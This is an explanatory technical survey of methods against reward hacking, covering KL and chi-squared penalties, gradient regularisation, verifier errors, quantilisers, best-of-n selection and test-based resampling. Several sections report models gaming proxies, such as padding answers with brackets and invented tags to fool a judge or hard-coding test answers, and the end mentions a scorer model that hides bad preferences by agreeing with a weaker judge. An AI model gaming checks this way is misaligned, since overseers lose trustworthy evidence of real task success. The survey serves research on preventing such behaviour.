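Relying on a KL penalty to prevent reward hacking means assuming that a policy close to its reference cannot go badly wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this is false for some kinds of error in the proxy reward. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy. An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise. For example, normal distributions are light-tailed and stock returns are heavy-tailed.

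Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is t⁻² for every t above 1. An error above one million then has probability 10⁻¹². Now change the policy so that such errors occur with probability 0.001, and scale down everything else very slightly to make room. The KL divergence is

0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

This change adds about 2,000 to the expected proxy reward, because a thousandth of the outputs now have errors above a million, and such errors average two million in this distribution. The other 99.9% of outputs are as good as before, so average true reward barely changes.

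Rarer and larger errors can raise the mean by the same amount with a smaller KL divergence. Raising the probability of errors above one billion to one in a million also adds at least 1,000 to the mean, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues' first theorem generalises this to any heavy-tailed distribution, showing that there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. They then construct a language-model policy that achieves this.

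With light tails, the same trick requires a very large KL divergence. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t), moving probability 0.001 onto errors above a million would require about 1,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as β shrinks towards zero, so weakening the penalty eventually helps.

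The heavy-tailed theorem proves that catastrophic policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed penalty weight β, KL divergence and proxy reward would more likely grow together, which leaves room for true reward to grow too. They are more worried about training that holds divergence at a fixed target. Once expected proxy reward is large, a policy at its divergence limit can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good. They support this part of their argument with a toy model but do not prove it.

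They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which kind of tail real reward models have. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot also looked roughly normal. They then searched directly for inputs that the larger model would overrate. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, which is too little to make this a good way to exploit the reward model under a KL penalty.

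Both reward models therefore look light-tailed. However, the tests measured the tail of the reward, not the tail of the error, and no search can cover every possible text. A developer can also rule out heavy tails by using a bounded reward, such as a test pass rate.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward would never make it fall, so they cannot explain Gao and colleagues' results. Kwa and colleagues think the errors instead depended on the true reward, although they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. They illustrate how such dependence can do harm with a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality but noisy only for outputs of middling quality. Very hard selection on this proxy picks middling outputs that were overrated by chance, because large errors are more common than excellent answers. A KL penalty gives no general guarantee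 against harm from this sort of dependence.

### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues did find a guarantee, but it requires a different measure of distance and one extra fact about the proxy. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and let σ stand for each reward's standard deviation there. For any policy that takes only actions the reference policy sometimes takes, in states it sometimes visits, they prove that

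(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ (proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

The last term contains the *chi-squared divergence*, χ². This is the ratio of each state-action pair's frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the reference policy, averaged under the new policy, minus one. If the right-hand side is positive, true reward must have risen, even though nobody measured it during training.

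The theorem also suggests that training should maximise proxy reward minus a penalty of σ_proxy · √(1 − r²) · √χ². The coefficient of √χ² is zero for a perfectly correlated proxy, 0.44 standard deviations of proxy reward at a correlation of 0.9, and 0.87 at a correlation of 0.5.

In the three-answer example r is about 0.88, and the guarantee works well:

| Policy | KL (nats) | χ² | True reward guaranteed | Actual true reward |
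|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Always the good answer | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Always the bad answer | 3.9 | 49 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The two optimised policies have nearly equal proxy rewards, but the bound separates them. KL divergence ranks them the same way with a much smaller difference, because it grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio while χ² grows with the ratio itself. In the heavy-tailed example above, the policy that cost 0.02 nats has a χ² of about a million. More generally, if the errors have a finite standard deviation σ, their average can rise by at most σ√χ², however heavy the tail. (The t⁻² distribution just misses this condition.)

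The bound also uses the occupancy measure, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities can almost never give a similar guarantee. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, distance in occupancy and distance in action probabilities are equivalent. In other settings, occupancy is difficult to compute, so they trained a discriminator network to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, and used its output to estimate the ratio between the two occupancy measures.

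They compared penalties in five settings: the traffic and insulin simulations described earlier, a simulated pandemic in which the policy sets lockdown rules, a chatbot with a gold reward model, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, because every tomato looks watered from there. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength. Higher is better, and traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

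| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states visited | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| χ² on states visited | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
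| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, true reward fell far below the reference policy's in every setting. Every penalty in the table prevented most or all of that fall. On the pandemic and insulin tasks, though, the penalties on actions only kept the policy about as good as it was before training. An occupancy penalty achieved about 86% of the available improvement on the insulin task, but only about a fifth on the pandemic task.

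Changing what the penalty measures mattered more than changing the formula from KL to χ². χ² did much better than KL in the tomato environment, slightly better in most other comparisons and worse in a few. For the chatbot, the difference of 0.13 was within the variation between KL runs. In the traffic environment, KL on states visited had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one run was very bad.

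Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength for each penalty using true reward, so the table shows what these penalties can achieve with ideal tuning. They also found that χ² and occupancy penalties worked across a wider range of strengths, which matters more to a developer who has to guess the right strength.

### Preparing for the worst proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* tackles the tuning problem by treating the true reward as unknown. Its method considers every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With the proxy rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one, this amounts to maximising

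r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − (proxy gain)² )

The subtraction inside the last square root is new. Raising the proxy by g standard deviations requires a χ² divergence of at least g², so this formula penalises only the divergence beyond that minimum. In the three-answer example, this raises the good policy's guaranteed true reward from 0.83 to 0.85.

The resulting policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. This is partly to be expected, because the new method maximises worst-case return. The policies were also competitive on true reward, so the extra caution reduced it little, if at all, on the tasks tested.

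Laidlaw and colleagues updated the discriminator only a few times per round of training, and its estimates were poor enough that the policy still visited states the reference policy never reached. Training the discriminator for longer was enough to improve the original method's worst-case performance. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the discriminator flagged no such states for any policy, either because there were none or because it failed to detect them.

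The method still needs a value for r, the assumed correlation between the proxy and true rewards. The researchers tried several values and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin because these gave the best worst-case return. This choice doesn't use the true reward, but a policy is protected only if the real correlation is close to the chosen one.

### Flat maxima instead of short distances

A policy may need to move far from the reference policy to become good, and a KL penalty restrains it whether or not the proxy reward is accurate in the region it is moving towards. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards regions where the proxy is accurate, however far they are from the reference policy.

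Their idea is that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks of the proxy. If adding a few stray brackets to an answer doubles its score, the score is probably wrong, because real quality rarely changes so abruptly. *Gradient regularisation* adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how the expected proxy reward responds to a small change in each parameter. This favours flat maxima, where small parameter changes barely affect the reward. The algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to correct the update.

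The supporting proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, but language models choose among discrete tokens, so the evidence is mostly experimental. In the first set of experiments, Qwen 2.5 models were trained against reward models on general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and later judged how often each model's answer beat a reference answer.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
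|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training, and the KL penalty still added 4 to 9 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a penalty is merely early stopping. The disagreement may be due to the algorithm. Gao and colleagues used PPO, which already restrained each update, while Ackermann and colleagues used a version of reinforcement learning that didn't, so a penalty could make more difference.

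A related experiment suggests that the path a policy takes during training matters, as well as how far it ends up from the reference policy. In a *reference reset*, the developer periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one, so the penalty starts again from zero. In theory, this should only weaken the penalty. The optimum is proportional to π₀ · exp(R̃/β) after the first stage and π₀ · exp(2R̃/β) after the second, so two stages at strength β have the same optimum as a single stage at β/2.

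Resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on Reddit summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a gold reward model, and no fixed value of β did as well. During each stage, the gradient kept shrinking after the reward levelled off, and as it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own outputs. Three of the four models tested gained between 7.9 and 16.1 points from resets, while the fourth lost half a point.

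### Training with verifiable rewards

According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the KL penalty in 2025 for training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, so that the models could move further from their starting point, while the developers of Kimi K2 kept it. Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues on school mathematics problems help explain why the practice varies. They trained the same models with two scorers: a rule that checks the final answer and format, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that compares the answer with the correct one. The table gives true accuracy on new problems.

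| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, models stayed useful with the penalty but became useless without it, and the unpenalised 1.5B model ended far below where it started. The unpenalised models learned to fill their answers with brackets and invented formatting tags, which earned high scores from the judge. Gradient regularisation did best in all four columns, although Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could encourage hacking if a proxy had a broad, flat region of wrong answers.

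In theory, a KL penalty might do little to prevent reward hacking when the scorer is strictly pass-or-fail. Every accepted answer has the same proxy reward, so the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each by the same exponential factor. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 5% of the time, and fails the check otherwise. With a penalty strength of β = 1, the optimal policy gives 61% correct answers and 8% accepted errors, and with β = 0.2 it gives 88% and 11%. There are eight correct answers for every accepted error at every strength, so a stronger penalty reduces hacks only by reducing correct answers in the same proportion.

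Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, used this result as a baseline and measured how far real training departs from it. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, a setup small enough for them to compute the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, a checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong one. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. At the start of training, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers.

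After training without a KL term, that share fell to 2.5%, with true accuracy at 97%, when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When a single wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share averaged 16% and true accuracy was 84%. This happened because all problems share the same parameters, so each problem that accepts a wrong answer raises that answer's probability on every problem, while each problem that rejects it lowers it. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

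The 16% average comes from ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median run ended with a slightly smaller share of hacks than it started with. But when the learning rate was three times as high, accepting the same wrong answer on every problem raised the share of hacks by about 60 percentage points, and all ten runs got worse. So dropping the penalty can reduce hacking or multiply it, depending on whether the checker's mistakes repeat across problems and on how large the training steps are. A network with about 100,000 parameters that does single-digit multiplication is very different from a coding agent, but a test suite that accepts the same trick on every task would also be making a repeated mistake.

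In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that no training method using only the model and the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers. They consider two possible worlds with identical training records, where the correct answers in one are the accepted errors in the other. Any update that suppresses the accepted errors, or hacks, in one world suppresses correct answers in the other, and there is no way to tell from the records which world is real. A KL penalty uses only the model and the verdicts, so the result applies to it. The theorem rules out a guarantee across all possible cases, but a penalty can still help in a particular one.

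Moya and colleagues avoid the limit by checking a sample of accepted answers for correctness. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee also depends on outside information, because nobody can know the correlation r without some measurements of true reward.

### When is distance the right thing to limit?

As Wahi's example showed, limiting distance from the reference policy works best when that policy almost never produces the outputs that the proxy overrates. Such outputs include the brackets and invented tags that fooled the judge, and cars blocking an on-ramp.

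For a KL penalty to help, good behaviour must also be close to what the model does before training. The smallest Qwen model solved 3% of its problems before training, so any good policy was far from its starting point. Since a reliable rule also scored its answers, the penalty mostly hindered training. The trade-off is more favourable for a chatbot that already writes good answers and trains against a fallible reward model.

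For a system that acts over many steps, the distance should be measured over the states it reaches, because the insulin controller could keep its actions close to the reference policy's and still harm the patient. If rare, enormous errors are possible, KL divergence is a poor choice even for a single answer, and a χ² penalty or a bounded reward is safer.

Developers still have to set the penalty's strength, and all the successful penalties here relied partly on an independent measure of quality or an assumption about r. A developer who has an independent measure could also use it to decide when to stop training. A penalty is therefore worth the extra trouble mainly where it produces better policies than early stopping, as it seems to have done in Ackermann and colleagues' instruction-following runs.

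## Does choosing less aggressively among sampled outputs reduce reward hacking?

Choosing less aggressively protects well against exploits a model would rarely produce on its own. Best-of-n and similar methods return only outputs the reference policy might have produced anyway, so a developer can bound the damage without knowing which outputs the scorer misjudges. But milder selection also misses some of the best outputs, and in experiments the setting that worked best varied with the scorer and the task.

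### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser as an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser ranks actions by expected proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution. That distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. With q = 1, the quantiliser imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring action the reference policy could take.

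The attraction is a guarantee with a short proof. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the proxy misses, and suppose this is never negative. The quantiliser takes each action in the top fraction with probability π₀(a)/q and never takes the others. (An action on the boundary may get a little less.) No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (π₀(a)/q) · c(a) = (expected cost of the reference policy)/q

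where Q(a) is the quantiliser's probability of taking action a. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 therefore costs at most ten times as much on average as the reference policy, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times as much. The proof makes no assumption about the scorer, so the bound holds even if the proxy gives its highest scores to the most harmful actions.

The same kind of bound holds for best-of-n, with q = 1/n. Best-of-n can return an output only if that output is among the n samples, which happens with probability at most n times the output's reference probability. The expected cost is therefore at most n times the reference cost. The same argument applies to any rule that returns one of n samples.

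Consider an exploit that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 outputs and that gets the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n returns it whenever it appears, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. A quantiliser picks it with probability 0.0001/q. For a single use, the chances are:

| Samples (n) | Best-of-n | Quantiliser with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
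| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% |

Drawing many samples does not by itself make reward hacking likely. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 outputs and returns a random one of the top 100. On average one of those 100 is the exploit, so the chance of returning it is about 1%, compared with 63% if the developer returns the top-scoring output. But best-of-100 has the same 1% risk and needs only a hundredth as many samples. The larger pool only raises the average proxy percentile of the returned output from about 99.0 to 99.5.

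A quantiliser can still have a better trade-off than best-of-n. In the three-answer example from earlier, a rare bad answer scores slightly above a common good one, and a mediocre answer scores well below both. This table compares the two methods when they have the same limit on how much more likely any answer can become:

| Limit on the increase | Quantiliser: bad answer | Quantiliser: true reward | Best-of-n: bad answer | Best-of-n: true reward |
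|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4% | 0.88 | 4% | 0.81 |
| 4 times | 8% | 0.86 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 times | 20% | 0.80 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 100 times | 100% | 0.40 | 87% | 0.47 |

With q = 0.5, the quantiliser never returns the mediocre answer, while best-of-2 returns it 24% of the time, when both samples are mediocre. When selection is strong, the quantiliser is slightly worse than best-of-n because it raises the bad answer's probability by the full amount allowed.

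### What the guarantee assumes

The bound's usefulness depends on how the reference policy behaves. If a coding model hard-codes test answers in 5% of its programs, and the tests score those programs highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.05 will hard-code answers every time. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the choice of reference distribution, and reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

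*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting a generative model to write what a good and extremely capable person would do, then drawing several samples and keeping the best. A single sample from a model of ordinary good people is very unlikely to be a plan for taking over the world or a solution to a problem in quantum chemistry, and stronger selection among samples makes both more likely.

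The guarantee also assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only lower the true reward. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), Carey treats the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part that averages at least −k under the reference policy. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantiliser's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q.

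This gives a way to choose q. Suppose, for illustration, that proxy rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 100 under the reference policy and k is 0.5. The guaranteed true reward is then 100 − 50q − 0.5/q. It peaks at 90 when q = 0.1. At q = 0.01 it falls to 49.5, the same as for pure imitation (q = 1).

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because the quantiliser may select against them. Suppose 90% of reference actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and 10% have a hidden harm of 9. If the harmful actions have the highest proxy rewards, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 chooses only harmful actions, and the average hidden effect falls from zero to −9. Carey proves that when hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

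### Tests of quantilisers are few and small

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) compared a quantilising agent with two other agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. One corrupt tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but had a true reward of zero. The quantilising agent explored the grid, picked a random tile whose observed reward was above a threshold, and stayed there. One of the other agents used Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action and mostly takes the best one. The other used a softmax version that chooses actions more randomly. The table gives average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

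| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilisers had similar observed rewards and usually far higher true rewards, but individual runs varied widely because an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed on it. The one-goal results are puzzling because all three thresholds lie between the rewards for empty and goal tiles, so they should leave the same two tiles to choose from and give an average of 0.45. The agents apparently didn't follow the simple rule exactly. With two and four goals, the results are close to the predicted 0.60 and 0.72.

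The softmax agent did badly even though it also chose at random. Everitt and colleagues explain this with an example in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt state. Choosing randomly among the actions nearly always ends in the corrupt state, whereas choosing randomly between the two states ends there half the time. A quantiliser that samples from a reference policy has some protection, because its bound depends on the total probability the reference policy gives the exploit, regardless of how many variants the exploit has.

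Everitt and colleagues also prove that if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, a quantiliser loses no more than about 6% of the maximum reward in the long run. The proof assumes that high-reward states are common and that the agent can stay in any state, which is true of few real tasks.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated games, using human demonstrations. Each quantiliser was a neural network that learned to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards. For a car climbing a hill, the proxy reward was how far right the car was. For a hopping robot, it was how far the robot leaned forward. In a pinball game, it was the ordinary score, while the true reward also penalised trapping the ball between two bumpers.

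The quantilisers had higher true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy in all three games. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, they did somewhat worse in two games and substantially better only with the hopping robot at q = 0.01. The pinball game should have suited quantilisers best, because it was the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. But the guarantee is for an exact quantiliser, and these networks only approximated one from limited data. With q = 0.1, for example, only 38 of the 380 pinball games remain to learn from.

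A related idea is *satisficing*, or aiming for an outcome that is good enough. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that use a model of their environment to keep the expected totals of several measures within a target range. They then use safety and performance criteria to choose among the ways of doing so. One objection to satisficing is that an agent could meet its target by building another agent that maximises. MIRI argues that a quantiliser would be less likely to do this if such delegation is rare in the reference distribution.

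None of these experiments used language models. For those, the evidence comes mainly from best-of-n and softer versions of it.

### Softer selection with language models

*Soft best-of-n* draws n outputs and returns one, chosen with probability proportional to exp(λ · proxy reward). With λ = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. A developer can therefore keep a large n without always picking the top-scoring output.

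*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tests this with Pythia, a family of small open language models. In one experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The researchers set the true reward equal to the proxy reward for most responses but reversed the relationship among the highest-scoring ones. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft selection with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 samples onward.

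A more realistic experiment used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The proxies were reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger gold model. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Where ordinary best-of-n overoptimised, soft selection with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak true reward and avoided the later fall. This is useful, but a developer who knew the right n could also have reached that peak by drawing fewer samples. Where the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

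The paper's tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the right setting of n or λ. It needs a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and works out how average true reward would change with the setting. For best-of-n, if r(u) is the average true reward at proxy percentile u, written as a number from 0 to 1, then

true reward at n = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

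HedgeTune finds the n at which the slope of this curve is zero. One set of scored outputs is therefore enough to predict results for many values of n. The researchers suggest getting the true scores from a stronger but more expensive reward model, or from a language model acting as a judge.

However, strong selection depends on a very small part of the data. With n = 1,000, about 95% of the returned outputs come from the top 0.3% by proxy reward. A developer who scored outputs at random would need roughly 33,000 true scores to get 100 from that region. Deliberately scoring more of the top outputs would reduce the number needed, but the method would still depend on an independent measure of quality.

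HedgeTune also relies on the paper's one-turning-point theorem, described earlier. The paper states it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose an output is good if it lies between the 50th and 90th proxy percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. The chance that best-of-n returns a good output is

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is 40% for one sample, 61% for three, 5% for 45 and 63% for 1,000, so the curve changes direction twice. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if r(u) itself changes direction at most once. Otherwise, a developer who stops at the first peak could miss a higher one, though in this example gaining two percentage points would take about 1,000 samples.

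The same paper introduces *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of samples and returns the best. When proxy rewards are evenly distributed, the resulting policy's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the best KL-penalised policy with the same expected proxy reward. A developer can therefore get nearly the same trade-off between proxy reward and divergence as with an ideal KL penalty, without training the model.

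### Selection that stops getting sharper

In theory, more samples need not make selection more aggressive. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse what any selection method can achieve with an imperfect scorer. Suppose the scorer's root-mean-square error is ε on outputs from the reference policy. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under that policy, so the mean squared error on the outputs it returns is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit on the average error is 0.1 with four samples and 1, the whole scale, with 400.

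Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can work well with the right n but can suffer from reward hacking when n is too large. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses the χ² penalty described earlier, but applies it when selecting outputs. The ideal policy under such a penalty gives each output a probability of

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, R̃(y) − t)/β

where R̃ is the proxy reward, β is the strength of the penalty and t is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. Outputs below the threshold are never chosen. Above it, an output's weight rises in a straight line with its proxy reward, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. In the three-answer example, setting t = 0.48 removes the mediocre answer and gives the bad one a probability of 4.5%, for a true reward of 0.88.

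The algorithm draws samples and accepts or rejects them so that the final choice approximately follows this policy. Extra samples make the approximation more accurate but don't change the policy, so performance stops depending on n once n is large enough. Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using an open reward model to score the answers. As n grew, best-of-n accuracy rose at first, then fell, while the proxy reward of its answers kept rising. With InferenceTimePessimism, accuracy and proxy reward both levelled off.

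This is better than a simple cap when nobody knows the right n, and in several cases the method also reached a higher peak than best-of-n. But the developer must still choose β, and no selection method can fully make up for a poor scorer. Huang and colleagues prove that every method has cases where it falls short of a good comparison policy by at least a quarter of ε√C, where C is one plus that policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy. The scorer's errors therefore matter more when the good outputs are further from what the model normally produces.

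### Trying again until the tests pass

With a pass-or-fail scorer, a common approach is to generate programs until one passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that allowing more attempts can't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Suppose each attempt has probability c of being correct and probability f of being wrong but passing anyway. A program that passes is then wrong with probability f/(c + f), regardless of how many attempts it took.

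More attempts can still do harm across a mixture of tasks, because they produce more answers to the hard ones. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with c = 50% and f = 1%, and half are hard, with c = 0.1% and f = 1%. A correct program is worth one point, a wrong program that passes costs one point, and giving up costs nothing. These are the average scores:

| Maximum attempts | Average score |
|---|---|
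| 1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 |

The best limit is six attempts. By then the model has solved nearly all the easy tasks, and most programs that pass later are wrong solutions to hard ones. A limit works here because after a long run of failures, the next program to pass is probably wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used its ordinary tests to accept programs and the much larger HumanEval+ test suite to judge whether those programs were correct. For each model, they drew 200 programs per task and tried several penalties for a wrong program, up to eight times the reward for a correct one. The best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models with high penalties it was zero, so it was better not to use the model.

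Programs that passed the tests were also more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model in 2024. The effect came mostly from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would have removed much of it.

The case for limiting the number of attempts depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a wrong program is no worse than no program, more attempts never hurt in this setting, although the gains eventually stop. Most of these wrong programs were ordinary mistakes. An agent that deliberately exploits tests could have a much higher f, and resampling would not reduce it.

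### Robots choosing among possible movements

Khattar and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of best-of-n outside language, using 60 simulated robot tasks that included grasping objects, working near people and avoiding obstacles. At each decision, the robot's policy proposed between 1 and 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator selected the one with the highest combined score for progress and safety. Some simulators were faulty, each with one of three errors: noise of about 10 centimetres in object positions, an arm that responded too weakly, or an arm that responded too strongly.

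Selection with an accurate simulator shows how much the errors cost, averaged over all tasks:

| Selection | Safe completion | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, faulty simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

The faulty simulators lost about half the improvement in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations.

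Results on some tasks got much worse with more candidates. With an over-responsive simulated arm, safe completion on the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. On one set of obstacle tasks, safe completion fell from 34% at 30 candidates to 14% at 50, then partly recovered at 75. In a banana-placing task, violations doubled from 40% to 80% between 5 and 50 candidates. Khattar and colleagues state that they chose these examples after seeing the results, so the examples show that sharp reversals can happen, but not how common they are.

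To see why selection went wrong, the researchers also counted decisions in which the chosen action was unsafe but the simulator had predicted it to be safe. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the count rose from 17 to 50 with the under-responsive arm and from 16 to 42 with the over-responsive one. This increase is expected when a few unsafe actions look both safe and productive, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one.

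Khattar and colleagues then kept 75 candidates and tried soft best-of-n at four levels of sharpness. This table shows the settings that they highlight for each error:

| Simulator error | Safe completion: top score | Safe completion: soft | Violations: top score | Violations: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
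| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Soft selection improved both measures in each row, but the best sharpness differed between errors. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of having a scorer. The gains of about four percentage points are only about one and a half standard errors if the 600 episodes in each condition count as independent, and the researchers compared several settings on the same tasks. Soft selection probably helps here, but a developer who had to choose the sharpness in advance should expect smaller gains than those in the table.

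Changing the scorer's weights for safety and progress was no more reliable. It raised safe completion at 75 candidates to 86% on the tasks near people, but across the wider set of tasks it made both measures worse when the simulated arm responded too weakly.

### When the scorer's errors are adversarial

In all these results, the scorer's errors are unintentional. A scorer could also be a capable model that prefers bad outputs and hides this by agreeing with a trusted but weaker judge in most cases. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it *adversarial Goodhart* when an agent deliberately makes a proxy worse.

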